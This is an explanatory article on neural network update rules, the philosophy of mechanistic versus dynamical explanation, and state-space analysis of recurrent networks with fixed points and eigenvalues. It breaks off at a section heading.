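# Explaining how a neural network's activity changes: units, features, update rules and mechanisms

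## Units, states and update rules

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Such networks now write software, translate text and recognise images. Engineers choose how to arrange the elements, but they do not program these abilities line by line. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections a little at a time until the outputs are good enough to use.

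The numbers inside a network change as inputs arrive, as a signal passes through its layers, and as training alters the connections. Each change follows an exact formula, and anyone with the network's files can compute it. But researchers still find it hard to say what a trained network is doing when it answers a question. Work on that problem draws on dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change under a rule, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. It also draws on philosophy, because people disagree about what would count as an explanation.

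### Units, weights and states

A *unit* is one element of a network. It holds a single number, its activation, which it computes from the activations of other units. A *weight* is a number that gives the strength of the connection from one unit to another. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave the usual definition of the influence of unit i on unit j, which is the activation of i multiplied by the weight from i to j. An active unit therefore pushes its neighbour's activation up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative.

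In most networks, a unit adds up these influences and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 through a weight of 2, and 0.2 through a weight of −3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the unit takes the value 0.4. If the second input rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the sum drops to −0.2 and the unit goes to zero. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

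A user sets the values of the input units and reads the answer from the output units. Between these are usually hidden units, which encode neither the input nor the answer. Smolensky pointed out that training never specifies what values the hidden units should have. Nobody decides in advance what they will stand for, which is one reason a finished network is hard to understand, even for the people who built it.

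The *activation state* of a network is the list of all its units' numbers at one step, treated as a vector. The *state space* is the set of all possible activation states, with one axis for each unit. For a network of two units, the state space is a plane, and the current state is a point on it. The state space of a large language model has thousands of axes, but distance and direction are defined the same way there as on the plane.

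An *update rule* is the formula that gives the next state, or the next weights, from the current ones. "Next" may mean the next moment, the next layer or the next round of training.

### From one moment to the next

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time, and carries its state forward from each item to the next:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h(t) is the activation state at step t and x(t) is the input at that step. The function F contains the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs, so the same F applies at every step. An earlier input can affect later steps only through its effect on h.

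Recurrent networks were the usual choice for text until the transformer, the design behind most current language models, began to displace them in 2017. They have since returned as components of transformers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use a recurrent rule called Kimi Delta Attention.

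The state in such a layer is a matrix S, which works as a small memory. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the layer computes a key vector k and a value vector v, and the memory's job is to return something close to v when the layer later multiplies it by k. *SWGDN* (2026) gives the rule for a close relative, Gated DeltaNet, in two lines:

S̄(t) = α(t) S(t−1)

S(t) = S̄(t) + β(t) (v(t) − S̄(t) k(t)) k(t)ᵀ

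The first line shrinks the old memory by a factor α, so that older content fades. In the second line, S̄k is what the faded memory returns for the key k. The layer subtracts this from the new value v and writes the difference back, scaled by β. If k has length 1, multiplying the updated memory by k gives (1 − β)S̄k + βv. The new value therefore replaces the old one completely when β = 1 and has no effect when β = 0. Kimi Delta Attention keeps the same correction step but uses a separate fading factor for each coordinate of the key, so some parts of the memory can last longer than others.

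The matrix S stays the same size however long the text becomes, whereas ordinary attention's memory grows with the text because it stores separate keys and values for every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains this growth in describing another model that mixes the two kinds of layer.

### From one layer to the next

A transformer also changes its state in a direction that has nothing to do with the order of the words. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers. Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") transform the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to what was already there:

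x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *GHC* that this rule forms the backbone of modern language models. The counter l runs over layers. The weights and the input text are fixed, and the text enters once, as x(0), before the first layer. The rule changes from layer to layer because each layer has its own function f_l with its own weights, whereas a recurrent network applies the same F at every step.

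The vector that the layers keep adding to is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, which is simply what one gets by writing the rule out from the start:

x(l) = x(0) + f_0(x(0)) + f_1(x(1)) + … + f_(l−1)(x(l−1))

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back through another, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. There is one residual stream per token position, but attention layers draw on several positions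 at once, so the vector at a single position does not determine its own next value. The x in the rule therefore has to stand for the vectors at all positions together.

Because the rule has the form "present state plus a change", many researchers treat depth as time. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) connects the rule with Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, which repeatedly calculates the current rate of change and takes a short step in that direction. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces this reading of deep networks back to work from 2017 and 2018. The analogy is loose because the way the change depends on the present state differs at every layer.

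Newer models have begun to modify the plain rule. Adding up every layer's output with equal weight can dilute the contribution of later layers as a network gets deeper, Li and colleagues note, and one remedy is to run several residual streams side by side. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this, with the update

X(l+1) = B_l X(l) + C_l F_l(A_l X(l))

where X holds the parallel streams. A_l blends them into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output among them, and B_l mixes the streams with one another. With a single stream, and with A, B and C all equal to 1, this is the plain rule again. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became numerically unstable when B was unrestricted and they stacked many layers. They therefore required the entries of B to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. A matrix with this property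 never lengthens a vector that it multiplies, so the mixing step cannot make the numbers grow without limit however many layers there are.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes Attention Residuals as one of the two updates the model is built on. They let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of having to accept the running total. The running total is then no longer enough to determine what happens next, so a complete description of the state must also include those earlier outputs.

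### From one training step to the next

During training the weights themselves change. Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let L(θ) be the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The simplest training rule, gradient descent, is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k))

The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η, a small positive number, sets how far. The arrangement of units, the loss function and, in the simplest case, η stay fixed. At each training step, the network runs on its examples from scratch with θ held constant, then discards the activation states once the gradient is known. Each training step therefore includes a full set of layer steps or recurrent steps.

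In practice, each step usually estimates the loss from a fresh batch of examples, so L changes slightly from one step to the next. Developers also seldom use the bare formula for large models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4 largely with Muon, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and transforms it before changing the weights. The next weights therefore depend on this running average as well as the current weights.

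### Smolensky's two equations

Smolensky's 1988 paper gives an early and unusually explicit statement of this picture. The activations of all the units form a "state vector". An *activation evolution equation*, with the weights as parameters, governs how that vector changes as units respond to one another. A *connection evolution equation*, the learning rule, governs how the weights change during training. On Smolensky's account, a network's knowledge lies in its weights, which play the role of a program in a conventional computer.

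Smolensky's claim was about people. He used the term "intuitive processor" for whatever is responsible for perception, fluent speech and other skilled behaviour that does not involve consciously following rules. He proposed that a list of numbers, one per unit, exactly defines the state of this processor at every instant, and that the processor is a dynamical system of the kind physicists study. He presented this as a hypothesis and said he would not argue for its scientific merit. The formal description does not depend on the psychology, and it fits present-day networks well. The recurrent step and the layer step are both activation equations, and gradient descent is a connection equation.

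Smolensky wrote both as differential equations in continuous time, and noted that modellers usually approximate the activation equation with discrete time steps. Today's language models are defined in discrete steps.

### A network of two units

A very small network makes the rules concrete. It has two units, and its update rule is

h(t+1) = W h(t) + input, with W = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

Each unit keeps three quarters of its own value, takes a quarter of the other's, and adds whatever input arrives. There is no nonlinear function, which makes this network far simpler than any in practical use. Suppose that it starts in the state (1, 0) and receives no input. At the first step unit 1 becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and unit 2 becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. Two more steps of the same arithmetic give the rest:

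| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

An input changes the states that follow. If the input (0, 0.5) arrives during the first step, the state after that step is (0.75, 0.75). This state is a fixed point, meaning that it stays the same without further input.

The same network can illustrate the other rules. Since 0.75a + 0.25b equals a + 0.25(b − a), each step without input moves each unit a quarter of the way towards the other. The new state is the present state plus a change, as in a residual stream. If the units moved together continuously at that rate, as in a differential equation, they would be at about (0.80, 0.20) after one unit of time. The discrete rule puts them at (0.75, 0.25), so the size of the time step noticeably affects the result. Each row and each column of W adds up to 1, a constraint that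 DeepSeek also placed on its mixing matrix.

For a training step, suppose that someone wants unit 1 to hold 0.5 after one step from (1, 0), and takes as the loss half the squared error. The error is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The gradient for the weight from unit 1 to itself is the error times the activation that came through that weight, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. With η = 0.4 the weight falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The weight from unit 2 to unit 1 does not move, because unit 2 was at zero and contributed nothing to the error, and the two weights into unit 2 had no effect on the loss at all. (Later examples keep the original W.)

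In the table, the two activations add up to 1 in every row, and the gap between them halves from each row to the next. Neither fact appears as a term in the update rule, which only specifies what each unit does with two numbers, so someone has to notice or derive them. Smolensky saw the same problem in networks of realistic size, where patterns over many units carry the recognisable meaning. A model's formal definition covers the interactions between units, but those between patterns "must be computed by the analyst", he wrote, and usually only approximately.

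The arithmetic in current models involves trillions of terms, but it is just as open to inspection. All 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* can be downloaded, so anyone with enough hardware could calculate the value of any unit in the model for any input. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) conclude that a complete mathematical description of this sort, with the whole model written out as one function, would be useless on its own for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a particular context.

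## When a description of change counts as an explanation

If a complete formula for a network does not explain its behaviour, we need to know what would. Philosophers of science have long argued about what counts as an explanation, mostly using examples from physics, biology and the study of movement. Two of their accounts recur in work on neural networks. In the first, scientists explain an event by deriving it from a general law, and in the second, by showing how the parts of a system work together to produce it.

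### Laws and mechanisms

According to the *covering-law* account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, scientists have explained a phenomenon once they can deduce it from one or more laws of nature and the conditions that held beforehand (summarised in Zednik, 2011, *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*). For example, they can deduce the moon's path from Newton's laws and the present positions and velocities of the Earth and the moon. The same laws also cover hypothetical cases, such as the path the moon would take if it were twice as far away. On this account, explaining and predicting are almost the same activity, because one deduction serves for both. This is also the account's weak point, since a falling barometer allows a good prediction of a storm but does not explain it.

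In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential statement of the *mechanistic* account, describing mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism more broadly, as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their definition does not require a start and a finish, so it also covers systems that run in cycles.

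To find a mechanism, researchers usually combine *decomposition* with *localisation*. They can decompose a system structurally, by dividing it into parts, or functionally, by breaking its behaviour down into simpler operations. Zednik points out that the parts may contribute nothing to the behaviour, and that the operations may not occur in the system. Localisation guards against both problems by assigning each operation to a part that carries it out, but a simple assignment is not always possible. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed a small recurrent network that he had trained to predict the next word of a sentence. He found several operations in it, such as identifying whether a noun was singular or plural. Each was a real step in the prediction, but it involved the whole hidden layer rather than any single unit.

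Researchers usually test whether a proposed part matters by intervening on it. Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while every other variable stayed fixed. Someone who knows the mechanism behind a behaviour therefore also knows where to intervene to alter it, which they could not learn just from knowing that the behaviour is regular.

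### The re-description fallacy

Critics of language models often argue that a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next token, and therefore cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the "re-description fallacy". The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and it still produces harmony. A brain is a collection of neurons that fire, and people think with it. The critics would also have to show that no system of this kind could have the capacity they deny. (Pointing out the fallacy does not establish that a model *can* reason. That depends on how its operations are organised, which someone has to find out by experiment.)

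For the same reason, matrix multiplication cannot explain a network's abilities. The description fits a network both after training and before it, when the weights were random and the output was useless, so it cannot account for the difference. The two-unit network with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 multiplies its state by a matrix, and it would still do so if the weights were 1.25 and −0.25. But the gap between the units halves at every step with the original weights and grows by half with the new ones. An explanation of why the gap closes has to mention that each unit moves part of the way towards the other.

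### Two fingers and one equation

A harder case is an equation that is short, accurate and good at predicting, but does not mention any parts. The standard example is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, published in 1985 to describe an experiment in which a person holds out both index fingers and moves them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. This is called anti-phase movement, because one finger flexes while the other extends. As the person speeds up, the fingers at some point switch involuntarily to in-phase movement, in which both flex and extend together. People who start in phase stay in phase, whether they speed up or slow down (Fuchs and Kelso, 2009, *Movement Coordination*).

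The model follows one quantity, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π (180°) for anti-phase movement. The equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

The pattern of movement stays the same when the right-hand side is zero. Since sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, the right-hand side equals −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ), which is zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π whatever the values of a and b. So both patterns are always possible in principle, and what matters is whether they survive small disturbances. Suppose that the fingers are slightly off anti-phase, at φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin(π + ε) is about −ε and sin(2π + 2ε) is about 2ε. Putting these into the equation gives

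dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

The disturbance therefore changes as e^((a − 4b)t). It dies out if b/a > 0.25 and grows if b/a is smaller. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

When b/a is above 0.25 there are two more fixed points, where cos φ = −a/(4b). They are unstable, and they mark how far a push can move the fingers from anti-phase before they end up in phase instead. Setting a = 1 gives these values:

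| b/a | Rate a − 4b | Largest push from which anti-phase recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 60° |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | about 34° |
| 0.25 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | none |

As the fingers speed up, anti-phase movement recovers more slowly from disturbances and withstands only smaller ones, until it cannot recover at all. Fuchs and Kelso treat this slower recovery and the larger random fluctuations that accompany it as crucial tests. An older theory held that the brain stores a program for each movement and switches programs above a certain speed. Under that theory, there is no reason to expect recovery to slow just before the switch. Fuchs and Kelso write that, after experimental tests of such predictions, the model has come to count as "an elementary law of movement coordination". The model also applies to coordination between an arm and a leg, and between two people who watch each other move.

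### Does the equation explain the switch?

It does by the covering-law standard. Given the speed and the starting phase, one can deduce which pattern will follow, and Zednik treats the model as a clear case of this kind of explanation. (His main thesis, which he supports partly with a simulated agent built by Randall Beer, is that other dynamical explanations are mechanistic.)

But φ and b/a both refer to things an observer can measure from outside. Nothing in the equation stands for a nerve or a muscle, so critics object that it only describes the switch. Defenders answer that it also predicts what would happen under conditions nobody has tried, which a description of the data would not. Craver replied that such a model may predict correctly without showing why the relations hold or when they would stop holding. Zednik agrees. The equation applies to fingers because they behave like a pair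 of coupled oscillators, but the equation alone can't be used to tell which systems behave this way.

The derivation above does explain why the switch is sudden, *if* the fingers obey the equation. What remains is why they obey it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, made this gap the basis of a general argument, and the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model is one of their main cases. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

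1. A model can describe or predict a phenomenon without explaining it.
2. To explain a phenomenon in neuroscience is to identify what causes it, and the causes are the organised parts and activities of a mechanism.
3. A model identifies these causes only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts.
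4. The variables in some dynamical models stand only for the behaviour of the whole system.
5. Such models therefore describe or predict, but do not explain.

The third step is the *model-to-mechanism mapping* (3M) requirement. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes Kaplan as saying that a model needs only one variable and one dependency that match the mechanism. The requirement also permits idealisation. Kaplan and Craver add that, among models that meet it, those with more relevant detail about the mechanism explain better.

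It is debatable whether the finger equation fails. Relative phase is arguably an organisational feature of two moving fingers, and the requirement allows variables of that kind. Lyre (2018), in *Structures, dynamics and mechanisms in neuroscience*, uses the model as one of four examples of how dynamical and mechanistic approaches might fit together. He treats them as "horizontal" and "vertical" directions of explanation that meet at certain points. But relative phase is also what needs explaining, and a variable that restates it does not explain what produces it.

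### Critics of the mapping requirement

Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero reject the sharp line between prediction and explanation. In 2008 they argued that models which describe what happens, and correctly predict what would have happened in other circumstances, "are sufficient as explanations". Ross is sympathetic to their conclusion but thinks this defence fails, because it appeals to predictive success when the dispute is about what else an explanation needs. In 2013 they gave a different argument, that some explanations in neuroscience rest on properties of a whole network and its dynamics, which nobody can obtain by dividing the system up and assigning operations to the pieces. They therefore accept mechanistic explanations for some phenomena and dynamical ones for others. This pluralism is appealing for artificial networks, where operations often involve many units at once. But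 Elman's network is a reason not to conclude too quickly that there is no mechanism just because no single unit performs the operation.

Ross's own objection begins with a different kind of question, namely why neurons with very different ion channels respond to current in the same way. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected electric current into single crab neurons and sorted them by their response. His class I neurons fire slowly when the current is weak and speed up smoothly as it grows. His class II neurons start firing only at a higher current, and their rate then changes little. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in rat hippocampal cells, crustacean motor neurons and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in the ion channels that make them fire. Potassium channels alone come in more than 100 molecular types. A detailed account of one cell will not explain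 why they all respond alike, because the others have different channels.

Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the crucial part of the answer in 1986. Models of class I neurons, once simplified, all begin to fire through the same kind of transition. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that one can transform every model with this transition into a single equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

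Here θ is a position on a circle, r is the input, and each full turn is one firing of the neuron. When r is negative, the equation has a stable resting point. When r is positive, the right-hand side is never zero, so θ keeps going round. Substituting u = tan(θ/2) turns the equation into du/dt = u² + r, so a full turn takes π/√r units of time. The firing rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero as the input grows, and this is class I behaviour.

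θ tracks the activity of the whole cell and r comes from outside it, so neither variable is a part of a neuron. Ross argues that the equation therefore fails the mapping requirement, and that adding details about ion channels would make the equation worse, because it would no longer cover the whole class. Using a term from the philosopher Robert Batterman, Ross calls this a *minimal model* explanation, one that shows why the details make no difference.

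Kaplan and Craver had considered this sort of case, and wrote that finding a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". That is fair when the phenomenon is the firing of one cell, but Ross has the better argument when it is the shared behaviour of many different cells. Ross concedes, though, that the equation alone does not explain this behaviour. The explanation also needs the steps that lead from the detailed models to the equation.

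The finger equation similarly comes from a larger model of two coupled oscillators, reduced to one equation through approximations, according to *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action* (Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues, 2016). Together with that derivation, the equation helps explain why fingers, limbs and pairs of people all switch in similar ways, but it does not identify what in the nervous system couples the two fingers.

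Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related objection. Some neuroscientists think that the brain applies the same few computations in many places, with different biological machinery in each. One candidate is normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a larger group. If they are right, examining the machinery in one place does little to explain why the computation is so common. Chirimuuta argues that researchers often explain such computations by how efficiently they represent information (*efficient coding*), much as biologists explain animal traits by natural selection. I suggest that a mechanist can accept this only with the proviso that a reason for a system to have a computation does not explain how the system performs it.

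Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, loosen the mapping requirement to defend trained networks as models of the brain against critics who say that such networks imitate vision without helping to explain it. Their version, 3M++, has two steps. Researchers first choose a level of description that is abstract but still "runnable", meaning detailed enough to produce behaviour when someone runs it. They then match the model to a brain using the same principles they would use to match two animals' brains. Two animals' brains do not correspond neuron by neuron, so it would be odd to require this of a network and an animal. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) considers both versions in asking when a language model could explain human language. It supports the looser one for a similar reason, because the original appears to require a fairly direct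 correspondence between components.

### Taking a clock apart and running it

In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a practice that combines parts and dynamics, which they call *dynamic mechanistic explanation*. Scientists first take a system apart in the laboratory. They then put it back together in equations whose terms correspond to the parts and operations, and calculate how these behave together over time.

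Their example is the circadian clock, which keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours in living things even without daylight or other cues. In the early 1970s Ronald Konopka bred fruit flies whose rhythms were too short, too long or absent, and traced all three defects to one gene, *period*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, rise and fall every day, with the protein lagging the RNA by about eight hours. They proposed a feedback loop in which the gene produces PER, PER enters the cell nucleus and shuts the gene down, and the gene starts up again once the PER has broken down.

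It is easy to imagine this loop going round for ever, but many such loops settle down to a steady level. To find out which would happen, Albert Goldbeter wrote five equations in 1995. The first gives the rate of change of the messenger RNA, M:

dM/dt = v_s K_Iⁿ/(K_Iⁿ + P_Nⁿ) − v_m M/(K_m + M)

The first term is production, which falls as the amount of PER in the nucleus, P_N, rises. The second is breakdown. The other letters are constants, such as the maximum rates v_s and v_m and the number n of PER molecules that must cooperate to block the gene. Each term therefore stands for an operation in the proposed mechanism, which satisfies the mapping requirement. The system went to a steady state for some values of the constants and oscillated with a period of 24 hours for others, which Goldbeter argued were biologically plausible. Changing the maximum rate at which PER breaks down moved the period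 between 19.3 and 64 hours, which suggested a possible explanation for Konopka's fast and slow flies.

One link in the mechanism turned out to be wrong. PER lacks the structure needed to attach to DNA, so it cannot shut down its own gene directly, and biologists spent the next decade finding the other molecules involved. The equations had still produced a realistic rhythm, which is a good reason not to accept a mechanism just because a simulation of it behaves correctly.

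The clock's regular rhythm also depends on how its cells are connected, which a list of one cell's parts would leave out. When David Welsh and colleagues separated the neurons that keep time in mammals, the neurons' periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although the whole animal keeps a very regular rhythm. Didier Gonze and colleagues then simulated 1,000 oscillators that influenced one another through a shared chemical signal. The periods varied much as Welsh had found when the signal's strength was set to 0, and the oscillators synchronised when it was set to 0.5.

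### Standards for artificial networks

In the debate about brains, an artificial network is the model and the brain is the mechanism. When researchers want to explain the network itself, the network is the mechanism and their simpler account of it is the model. They have an advantage over biologists because they can change any activation at will.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four criteria for an explanation in this field:

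- It is *model-level*: it concerns the neural network, and leaves aside the software around it, such as tools and prompting methods.
- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that are really there in the network, and not just to convenient fictions that help with prediction.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

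The causal-mechanistic criterion excludes correlations, appeals to purpose and appeals to general laws. A network equation like that of Haken, Kelso and Bunz would not qualify, however accurate its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining a field and do not call work outside it useless. They acknowledge that the model-level criterion is a limitation, because people mostly deal with whole systems. An explanation of one network may reveal little about a group of AI agents that work together.

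They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it leads to the same outputs, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. For example, the two-unit network takes three steps to get from (1, 0) to (0.5625, 0.4375). Multiplying the starting state once by the matrix [[0.5625, 0.4375], [0.4375, 0.5625]] gives the same result as the three steps for every starting state. This single multiplication is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it has no intermediate steps to match the network's two intermediate states.

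A copy of the network would match it perfectly but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect an explanation both to match what it explains closely and to compress it into a form that helps people understand it. These two goals conflict, and they accept that the right balance depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, share the mechanistic standard but think researchers draw two wrong conclusions from it. One is that studying a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for looking inside it. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and patterns of error can be evidence for or against a proposed algorithm. For instance, if a network adds long numbers by carrying digits, one might expect its mistakes to cluster in sums with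 many carries.

Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Researchers often break activity down into features using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, and the number of features depends on how they set it up. Many take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists have no single correct level of analysis either. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, and a mechanism with its own parts in an account of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

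Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations. Both views allow descriptions at different levels of precision, so in practice they are closer than this suggests. They conflict when two decompositions at the same level predict the effects of every intervention equally well. Experiments can rule out parts that don't affect what a network does, but they could not decide between those two decompositions.

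## State-space analysis: trajectories, fixed points and attractors

Researchers use state-space analysis to look for a mechanism in how a network's whole activation state moves, without first working out what each unit does. They look for where the state comes to rest, and test which disturbances die out and which last. The method suits recurrent networks best because the same update rule applies at every step, so one map of the state space covers the whole run.

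The two-unit network from earlier shows what they hope to find. When it started at (1, 0), its activations always added up to 1 and the gap between them halved at every step. Let s = h₁ + h₂ be the sum and d = h₁ − h₂ the difference. Adding the two lines of the update rule gives a rule for s, and subtracting them gives a rule for d:

s(t+1) = s(t) + x₁(t) + x₂(t)

d(t+1) = 0.5 d(t) + x₁(t) − x₂(t)

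Each of these is a *closed update rule*, which gives a quantity's next value from only its own present value and the input. Neither unit has such a rule, because each unit's next value also depends on the other unit. In the new coordinates, we can see that the network stores the sum of everything it has received and loses half of the difference at each step. The input (0, 0.5) in the earlier example raised s from 1 to 1.5 and brought d to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is why both units ended up at 0.75.

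The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are *eigenvectors* of the weight matrix W, which scales them without turning them. The scaling factors, here 1 and 0.5, are the *eigenvalues*. A nonlinear network with a thousand units rarely has coordinates like these that apply across its whole state space. But it may have them near certain points, and the method is to find those points.

### Finding fixed points and slow points

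Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save many of the states it visits.
2. Starting from each saved state, and with the weights held fixed, adjust the state so as to make q(h) = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²/N as small as possible. This is the squared distance that the state would move in one step without input, divided by the number of units N.
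3. Keep the states where q is zero to within numerical precision, which are fixed points, and those where it is merely very small, which are *slow points*.
4. At each of these points, replace the update rule with the linear rule that fits it best there (linearisation).
5. Read off the eigenvalues of the linear rule.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used this formula for q for networks that run in discrete steps, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time and minimised half the squared speed, which is roughly equivalent.

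In the two-unit network, one step without input changes each unit's activity by a quarter of the difference d between them, so q = d²/16. At (1, 0), q is 0.0625. The steepest descent on q from there lowers unit 1 and raises unit 2 by equal amounts, so the search ends at (0.5, 0.5). A search from (2, 1) ends at (1.5, 1.5). Searches from enough starting states trace out the line on which both units are equal. This is a *line attractor*, a line of fixed points that nearby states move toward without changing their position along it. A network can use position along such a line to store a number that varies continuously.

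Running the network forward until its activity stops changing finds attractors, and running it backward finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds a *saddle*, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a ball that comes close will roll down one side or the other, so saddles often mark the boundary between two outcomes.

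Slow points matter because few tasks need a memory that lasts forever. If each unit in the small network kept 0.74 of its own value instead of 0.75, the eigenvalues would be 0.99 and 0.49, and the only exact fixed point would be (0, 0). But the sum would still take about 69 steps to halve, which is long enough for a task that lasts ten steps. A search for exact fixed points would miss this memory. Sussillo and Barak also describe "ghosts", places where q has a minimum above zero because a fixed point has just disappeared. Trajectories still slow down there and converge on a common path.

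### Reading the eigenvalues

Let Δh be the displacement of the state from a fixed point h*. The linear rule is

Δh(t+1) ≈ J Δh(t) + K x(t)

The matrix J lists how much each unit's next value changes when another unit's present value changes slightly, and K does the same for the inputs. A displacement along an eigenvector of J grows or shrinks by the factor λ at each step, and therefore by λᵏ after k steps. The eigenvalues then have a direct reading:

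| Eigenvalue λ | What happens to a displacement |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | It decays |
| 1 | It stays, so the network can use it as memory |
| Above 1 | It grows |
| Between −1 and 0 | It decays and changes sign at every step |
| A complex pair of size r and angle ω | It rotates by ω at each step, and its size changes by the factor r |

The time constant, 1/|ln |λ||, is the number of steps a decaying displacement takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. It is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. In continuous time, a displacement decays if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

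Sussillo and Barak tested whether the eigenvalues at a fixed point predict how fast the state rotates. Their network of 200 units had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of the loop that the state followed. The imaginary part of the eigenvalue there closely matched the required frequency, although the state stayed well away from the fixed point.

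Eigenvalues can be misleading when the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. For example, the matrix [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]] has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, which the table lists as decay, but activity that starts at (0, 1) grows fourfold before it fades. The network goes to (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), then (3, 0.125). A 2026 study discussed below found that some networks rely on this kind of temporary growth.

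### What the linear picture guarantees

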